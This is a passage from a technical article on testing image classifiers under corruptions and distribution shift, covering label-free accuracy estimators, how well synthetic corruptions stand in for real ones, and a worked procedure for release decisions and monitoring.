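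No theory guarantees that this method works. Baek and colleagues call the match between the lines unintuitive and found it reliably only among neural networks. For other models, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, the slopes generally differed. Agreement also cannot reveal mistakes that all the models share. If fog made every network mistake the same white trucks for ships, the networks would still agree and the predicted accuracy would be too high.

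ALine-D needs several models, but these can be saved versions from a single training run. With versions of a ResNet-18 saved every five passes through the data, its average estimation error on CIFAR-10.1 was 2.19 points, compared with 1.11 points with independently trained models.

### Average thresholded confidence

A tester with only one model can use that model's confidence instead. In average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, the tester first finds a threshold t for which the share of clean images with confidence above t equals the model's clean accuracy. The predicted corrupted accuracy is then the share of corrupted images with confidence above t. Confidence can mean the probability of the chosen class or a score based on entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes.

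Suppose a model gets eight of ten clean images right, and its confidence is above 0.70 on exactly eight of the ten. The threshold is then 0.70. If five of ten snowy images have confidence above 0.70, the predicted accuracy in snow is 50%.

The eight confident clean images need not be the eight correct ones. What matters is that two kinds of exception cancel out:

predicted accuracy - true accuracy = (share wrong but above t) - (share right but below t)

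ATC sets t so that the share of clean images with confidence above t equals the network's accuracy on them. A higher t therefore compensates for a network that is overconfident everywhere. The method fails when corruption makes the network more confident in its mistakes than it was on clean images. Suppose that under noise, the network gets 45% of the images right with confidence above t, 5% right below t, 25% wrong above t and 25% wrong below t. Its true accuracy is 50%, but ATC predicts 70%, the share of images above t.

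Adaptation during testing may make this worse. Many adaptation methods adjust a network to make its predictions more certain, which can strengthen a wrong answer without correcting it (Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao, 2026). *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, the paper that makes this point, reports calibration errors of 18.0% for a vision transformer and 14.7% for CLIP with earlier adaptation methods, on the 100-class version of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. These figures do not show whether the models were over- or underconfident, and the experiment did not involve ATC. Still, a threshold chosen before adaptation is unlikely to suit the adapted network.

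Baek and colleagues compared ATC with their own methods. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points. The average confidence method takes a model's mean confidence as its predicted accuracy.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 5.94 |
| CIFAR-10-C, saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 2.03 |
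| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

On fog, snow and saturation, ATC is nearly as accurate as ALine-D and needs only one model. ATC's errors are larger for models with low accuracy after the shift. In the last two rows, its estimates are off by about 12 points. ATC itself gives users no way to detect such errors, whereas users of the agreement method can check its R-squared.

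These three corruptions are easy cases, since clean accuracy already predicts accuracy on them well. The table has no row for Gaussian noise. Even an error of 1.3 to 1.5 points is about as large as the differences between shortlisted models, so these methods are better for checking whether a model reaches a required accuracy than for choosing between models with similar accuracy.

### Confidence and dispersity

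Strong corruption can make a network predict the same few classes repeatedly. Its confidence may stay high, but the spread of its predictions across the classes, called dispersity, shrinks. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu et al., 2025) compares 12 scores based on confidence, dispersity or both. One dispersity score, class entropy, measures how evenly the network's probabilities, averaged over all images, are spread across the classes.

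Their best score overall was the nuclear norm, which reflects both properties. Put the model's probabilities in a table P with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. The singular values of P measure how far the table extends along each of several perpendicular directions, and

nuclear norm score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

The following values, calculated for ten classes and many images, show how the score differs from confidence.

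| Model's answers | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, spread equally over all ten classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, half "frog" and half "truck" | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Certain, always "frog" | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 10% for every class on every image | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program that always answers "frog" now gets a low score, despite its perfect confidence and stability. But a network that confidently classified every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat could still score 1.00, because without labels the score can't detect a consistent swap of two classes.

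### One model across many corruptions

Deng and colleagues test two tasks separately. The first is to predict one model's accuracy on many test sets, for example to find out which weather conditions will reduce it. They use five networks on the 95 test sets in ImageNet-C (19 corruption types at five severities) and on a 3D variant, which uses scene depth to make the effects more realistic. For example, its fog is thicker in front of distant objects. The variant's six corruption types are near focus, far focus, two kinds of motion blur, flash and fog. The table gives R-squared between each score and the network's accuracy, first for ImageNet-C and then for the 3D variant.

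| Network | ATC | Class entropy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.977, 0.991 | 0.885, 0.903 | 0.991, 0.975 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.977, 0.989 | 0.855, 0.707 | 0.995, 0.977 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.409, 0.982 | 0.813, 0.772 | 0.967, 0.976 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.958, 0.989 | 0.915, 0.933 | 0.989, 0.976 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt | 0.976, 0.973 | 0.898, 0.940 | 0.964, 0.970 |

On ImageNet-C, the nuclear norm has an average R-squared of 0.981 and ATC 0.859, but the difference comes mostly from one network, ConvNeXt. Without it, ATC's average is 0.972. On the 3D variant, ATC is slightly better than the nuclear norm for all five networks. The ConvNeXt result is still a reason for caution, because the problem would not have been visible in its results on the 3D variant. That variant has no noise or compression, and ConvNeXt's confidence may be misleading on those corruptions, though Deng and colleagues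 do not test this.

The nuclear norm is not an accuracy, so a tester would first have to fit a line relating it to accuracy on simulated corruptions, then apply that line to unlabelled pictures from the camera. Deng and colleagues did this for several real datasets and found that the datasets fell close to the line. ATC does predict an accuracy, but a constant error does not affect R-squared, so predictions that were always ten points too high could still have an R-squared of 1.

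### Many models on one corruption

The second task is to rank many models on a single unlabelled test set. A score can do well on the first task and badly on this one, as in this example with two invented networks. Each cell gives the predicted accuracy, then the true accuracy.

| Network | Fog | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| U | 88%, 80% | 66%, 52% |
| V | 84%, 85% | 58%, 60% |

For each network, the predictions correctly rank noise as more harmful than fog. But they rank U above V on both corruptions, although V is more accurate on both, because U is more overconfident. Comparisons between corruptions on the same network are more reliable because the network's tendency to be overconfident stays roughly constant.

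Deng and colleagues found a similar contrast on CIFAR-10. ATC had an average R-squared of 0.902 for three individual networks across many corruptions, but when they used it to rank 65 networks under Gaussian noise at severity 5, its Spearman correlation with accuracy was only 0.220. The table compares this ranking result with one for ImageNet models under blur at severity 5.

| Score | ImageNet, blur | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise |
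|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.816 | 0.049 |
| ATC | 0.937 | 0.220 |
| Class entropy | 0.783 | 0.810 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.961 | 0.939 |

The last column is the study's most useful result for someone choosing from a shortlist of networks. Miller and colleagues found that clean accuracy was no help in choosing a network for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, but the nuclear norm, which needs no labels, ranks the networks almost correctly. Deng and colleagues did not include clean accuracy in their comparison or calculate partial correlations, so they did not test whether the nuclear norm merely repeats the information in clean accuracy. That is unlikely for noise, given the earlier finding, but possible for blur on ImageNet, where clean accuracy is already a fairly good predictor.

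The benchmarks favour dispersity because they contain equal numbers of images from each class. A motorway camera may record fifty cars for every bicycle, so even a perfect classifier's predictions would be very uneven. Deng and colleagues tested this by making the classes in ImageNet-C unequal. The nuclear norm remained reliable as long as the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but became less reliable below that ratio. Class entropy did poorly at every level of imbalance tested, while average confidence was hardly affected. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, where some species are much rarer than others, ranking models by class entropy gave a correlation of -0.415 with performance. For future work, Deng and colleagues suggest that an operator who knows roughly how often each class appears could compare the model's predictions with those frequencies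 instead of with an even spread.

### Effective invariance

Another kind of score measures whether a model's answer stays the same when an image is changed. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2022) defines effective invariance for one image as 0 if the model's answers before and after the change differ. If they match, it is √(p × p′), where p and p′ are the model's confidence in the answer before and after the change. For example, if a model is 90% confident that a picture shows a truck and 40% confident in the same answer after a rotation, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

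They tested 150 ImageNet models using rotation and colour removal. Models with higher average scores tended to be more accurate on both familiar and shifted test sets, and the relation also held for a single model across different test sets. The score therefore has some use for comparing models and for comparing test sets, but any stable answer scores well, and a program that always predicts "frog" with certainty would score a perfect 1. The choice of image change probably matters too, because a network that has learned to ignore colour has not necessarily learned to ignore noise.

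## Testing a vision model for the conditions it will meet

Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, describe a small network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. They designed it for farmers' phones in parts of Bangladesh with few plant experts. It classified 99.57% of the uncorrupted test images correctly, but only 23.85% after the strongest increase in brightness. The table gives its results for all five corruptions they tried.

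| Corruption | Accuracy at severity 5 | Mean accuracy, severities 1–5 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 67.81% | 91.85% | 7.72 points |
| Gaussian blur | 64.06% | 90.40% | 9.18 points |
| Lower brightness | 23.21% | 65.88% | 33.69 points |
| Added noise | 20.16% | 63.37% | 36.20 points |
| Higher brightness | 23.85% | 56.40% | 43.18 points |

The average accuracy over the five corruptions is 73.6%, which is far below the accuracy on compression and blur and above the accuracy on the other three. Accuracy also falls in different ways as severity increases. Under noise, it is still 97.11% at severity 2 but drops to 67.33% at severity 3, whereas a brightness increase already lowers it to 90.21% at severity 1.

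Clean accuracy alone would not have shown any of this because of how the team collected the images. They photographed the plants under controlled light that kept out direct sun, discarded blurred pictures and evened out the brightness between sessions. The test images came from the same collection, so they could not reveal a weakness in sunlight. Mandal and colleagues give much the same explanation, but it is incomplete because the network copes well with moderate blur, even though the team excluded blurred pictures as well as direct sun.

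The clean test was also a poor guide to how to train the network. Training without augmentation raised clean accuracy by 0.16 points, or three of the 1,870 test images, and took less than a third of the time. Mandal and colleagues kept the augmentation anyway because farmers will take pictures in varied light. They report corruption results only for their own network, which beat the best of six pretrained competitors on the clean test by about five images. Any of the six might do much better than theirs in bright light. They describe the corruption test as a stand-in for a future field test, so the 23.85% figure is not a forecast of performance in real sunlight.

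### Synthetic and natural shifts on ImageNet

How well a simulated corruption can replace a field test depends on which real change it is meant to represent. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including several natural shifts, which are unmodified images from other sources. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy well on four of these shifts, with an R-squared of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

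A model's effective robustness is its distance above the line for standard models. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24. Several models were far above the line under corruption but almost exactly on it for ImageNet-V2. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were more closely related to the natural shifts than others, but networks trained on those two gained little effective robustness on the natural shifts.

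This is good evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence about real fog or noise, because ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs, on which learning to ignore noise does little to improve a network's accuracy.

A model can lose accuracy in use for reasons unrelated to image quality. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs. Its accuracy was 72.8% on new pictures from the same source, 71.4% on pictures from an older camera system and 43.3% on pictures from France. Training with AugMix raised accuracy on the French pictures to 44.6%, and training with DeepAugment lowered it to 40.9%. A tester who simulated only camera faults would have missed the much larger effect of unfamiliar buildings.

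### Real blur, fog, snow and night

Hendrycks and colleagues also directly compared simulated and real damage. They searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 classes. The table compares accuracy on these pictures with mean accuracy on the four blurs in ImageNet-C, calculated from their error rates. The gains are relative to the ordinary ResNet-50.

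| Network | Simulated blur | Real blur | Gain, simulated | Gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35% | 41.3% | – | – |
| Trained with speckle noise | 38% | 43.1% | 3 | 1.8 |
| Pretrained on ten times more images | 41% | 45.2% | 6 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 42% | 45.7% | 7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment | 45% | 45.8% | 10 | 4.5 |
| AugMix | 46% | 45.6% | 11 | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 55% | 48.3% | 20 | 7.0 |

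Simulated blur puts 41 of 45 pairs of networks in the same order as real blur, counting three networks not listed here. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the simulated corruptions track real ones. That is fair for the order of the networks, but less so for the size of their gains. The larger network and the one with more pretraining kept almost two thirds of their gain when the blur was real, while AugMix and DeepAugment, alone or together, kept between 35% and 45%. Part of the augmentation gain may come from training images that resemble the simulated blur, as Mintun and colleagues found for other corruptions. These shares are rough, because each accuracy was measured on 1,000 pictures and has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

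The match is less even for weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) trained segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, on clear scenes. They then tested the models on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

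| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 types | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The low correlation for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Agnihotri and colleagues call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy based on the correlation for the mean. That seems too generous, because a model that is good at clear street scenes will tend to score well on both simulated and real damage, and the correlations don't adjust for this. They could also be different for classifiers.

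Even two simulations of the same fault can rank models differently. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports results for motion blur from ImageNet-C and from its 3D variant. An ordinary ResNet-50 and SynCLR, a model trained on computer-generated pictures, have almost the same clean accuracy (80.1% and 80.5%). On the ImageNet-C blur, the ResNet-50 leads by 47.6% to 37.5%. On sideways motion blur in the 3D variant, it trails slightly, by 54.3% to 54.8%.

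*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, warns that results on 32-by-32-pixel images do not predict robustness on larger ones. Much of the evidence on generalisation measures comes from the smaller size, so a developer should repeat any test of these measures at the resolution the product will use.

### Higher clean accuracy with lower shifted accuracy

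In most of the studies so far, clean accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift, though sometimes only weakly. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases in which models with higher clean accuracy tended to be less accurate after the shift. Their main example is Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals on which Miller and colleagues found a weak positive relation.

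They took ten copies of one network, each trained with a different random seed, and froze everything except the last layer. They retrained that layer from scratch for one to ten passes through the data, using ten seeds for each number of passes, which gave 1,000 classifiers. In nearly all ten networks, classifiers with higher clean accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital, mainly because of how many passes they were trained for. The differences in clean accuracy were small, so the team widened the range by training another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The downward trend was then obvious, although among weaker classifiers accuracy at the new hospital rose with clean accuracy.

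An invented animal classifier shows how this can happen. It judges some pictures by the animal's shape, which is right 85% of the time at every site. It judges the rest by the background, which is right 95% of the time at the training site but only 30% of the time at a new one.

| Pictures judged by background | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 74% |
| 80% | 93% | 41% |

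Choosing the classifier with the higher clean accuracy means choosing the one that relies more on the background. Similarly, Teney and colleagues prove that in linear regression, under their assumptions, adding a feature whose relation to the answer changes after the shift lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on shifted data.

An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues reported no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that its choice of models hid the pattern. When they plotted only their own classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the falling trend disappeared. In support, they also cite a later comparison of optimisers by Naganuma and colleagues, which covered more training settings than earlier work and found a wider variety of relations than a single line.

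Teney and colleagues say they cannot estimate how often this matters in practice. They found inverse relations to some extent in four of five further datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds, so its shift is largely artificial. The 24,000 extra classifiers are also unlike a normal shortlist. But a reversal can also occur under image corruption. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a negative slope for Gaussian noise among networks trained without augmentation. It therefore makes sense to save versions from earlier in training and test them on shifted images before discarding them because their clean scores are slightly lower.

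### An evaluation procedure

These results suggest eight steps for a developer with several candidate models.

1. Use clean accuracy to remove candidates that are clearly too weak.
2. List everything that can degrade or change an image between the scene and the model.
3. Set the strength of each simulated corruption from measurements at the site.
4. Keep some corruption types out of training and tuning.
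5. Set a minimum accuracy for each condition before looking at any results.
6. Test the exact version that will run, and report each corruption family and the worst case beside the average.
7. Check the leading candidates on labelled images from the field.
8. Keep measuring after release.

Clean accuracy is enough for step 1 when the candidates had the same kind of training, their scores differ by several points, and earlier models show a close relation between clean and corrupted accuracy for the expected type of damage, as they do for fog and brightness on CIFAR-10-C. Tests on corrupted images are needed when the candidates' scores are close, when the candidates differ in augmentation or pretraining, when noise is a main concern, or when the contract requires a certain level of accuracy.

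*CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) is a useful model for step 2. It tested 26 crowd-counting networks on 23 corruptions, arranged in the order they affect the image, from weather and shadows through the lens and sensor to video compression, with two added families for distracting objects and hidden people. Blur in the distant part of the scene raised the counting error most, by an average of 99%, followed by overexposed highlights (86%), haze (84%) and Gaussian noise (82%). Cast shadows raised it by only 12%. Accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict error on corrupted ones. The ranking of corruptions may not hold for classification, which is a different task, but the list includes lens flare and lost video packets, which the standard benchmarks lack. The list for a particular site should also include changes that no filter can imitate, such as the French shop fronts.

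### Setting severities and choosing held-out corruptions

Existing automatic image-quality scores may be a poor way to set severities. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network*, tested four scores that need no clean original, using three classifiers and the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in ImageNet-C. The rank correlations between quality and accuracy ranged in size from 0.01 to 0.43. For single images, the scores were little better than chance at predicting whether the classifier would be right. Most such scores are designed to match human ratings of how good a picture looks, and a classifier may depend on other features. Drenkow and Unberath propose a score tuned to the classification task, which did better.

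Physical measurements are a safer basis. Hasan and Peng set low light by an exposure multiplier and compression by the H.264 video quality setting. For rain and snow, they kept contrast, brightness and colour within the ranges found in real photographs of such weather. They also inspected the altered images to check that people were still visible, and corrected the label when cropping or an obstacle removed someone from view.

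Testers can calculate motion blur in a similar way. A vehicle at 20 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during an exposure of 1/200 of a second. If the camera records 50 pixels per metre, the blur is 5 pixels long. At dusk the exposure might be 1/50 of a second, which lengthens the blur to 20 pixels. If the software shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width before classification, the 20-pixel blur becomes 5 pixels long.

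Held-out corruptions should differ from the training corruptions in more than name. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on motion blur from a shaking camera also helped with defocus blur, and the reverse. Holding out defocus blur while training on motion blur is therefore an easy test, and holding out all blurs is harder.

The version under test matters because developers often compress a network before installing it. Storing the plant-disease network's numbers as 8-bit integers lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.22 points. In the crowd-counting study, the same kind of compression changed the models' ranking on corrupted images, helping some and harming others. Results from a corruption test of the uncompressed network may therefore not apply to the compressed version on the phone.

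Some evidence also supports reporting the worst case. In the street-scene study, a model's lowest score across the 15 corruptions correlated slightly more strongly with its performance in real bad weather than its mean score did.

### A release decision with two models

Suppose a road operator must choose between two vehicle classifiers, G and H. The operator uses last year's recordings to estimate how often each condition occurs, sets a minimum accuracy for each, and tests both models on images artificially corrupted to match the strength of those conditions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

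| Condition | Share of images | Model G | Model H | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Noise in low light | 10% | 80% | 82% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 8% | 84% | 83% | 75% |
| Fog | 4% | 58% | 78% | 70% |
| Strong compression | 8% | 90% | 88% | 80% |

The expected accuracy is the sum of each accuracy multiplied by its share. For G it is

0.70 × 96 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.08 × 84 + 0.04 × 58 + 0.08 × 90 = 91.4%

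and for H it is 90.8%. An unweighted average over the four kinds of damage favours H instead, by 82.8% to 78.0%, because it gives fog a weight of one quarter.

G has higher clean and expected accuracy than H, but it falls 12 points short of the minimum for fog. If the operator needs to use the classifier in fog, only H is acceptable, although its expected accuracy is 0.6 points lower. If staff can take over whenever fog appears, G is better, with 92.8% accuracy on the remaining images against 91.3% for H. If more than about 7% of images are foggy, H also has the higher expected accuracy.

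The fog scores come from simulated fog, which was a poor guide to real fog in the street-scene study, so the operator needs field images. The budget covers labelling 400. A random sample of that size from the whole year would include only about 16 foggy images, so the standard error of H's accuracy in fog would be about 10 points. The sample would also be too small to show reliably which model is more accurate overall. Both models are tested on the same images, so the uncertainty depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 8% of images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.08/400), or 1.4 points, which is more than twice the expected difference.

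It is better to spend all 400 labels on foggy images, because the decision depends on them. Suppose H gets 304 right, or 76%. The standard error is

√(0.76 × 0.24/400) = 0.021

and the 95% interval is 71.8% to 80.2%. Its lower end is above the minimum of 70%, so H passes. If G gets 232 right (58%), its interval is 53.2% to 62.8%, and it fails.

Under this rule, a model needs at least 298 correct answers, or 74.5%, to pass. A model with a true accuracy of 72% meets the requirement but would pass only about one time in seven. An operator who finds this too strict can label more images or accept a higher risk of releasing a model that does not meet the requirement.

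The calculation assumes that the 400 images are independent. If they come from 20 foggy mornings with 20 pictures each, pictures from the same morning will have similar light and traffic. If the results for two pictures from the same morning have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The sample is then equivalent to about 138 independent images, and the interval for H widens to between 68.9% and 83.1%, so H no longer passes. More pictures from the same 20 mornings would help little, so the operator should collect pictures from other mornings.

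### Monitoring after release

The shares in the table are forecasts, and the operator can easily check them after release by logging exposure, compression settings and the local weather. If fog turns out to make up 10% of images, the expected accuracies need recalculating.

The label-free estimators from the previous section can show when unlabelled images start to seem harder for the model, but they can miss mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The operator should therefore keep labelling a small sample of images. With 100 labelled images a month and an accuracy of about 91%, the standard error is 2.9 points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. Combining four months of samples reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. If bad weather is rare, the operator should reserve part of each month's sample for bad-weather images, then weight the results by how often each condition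 occurs when calculating overall accuracy.
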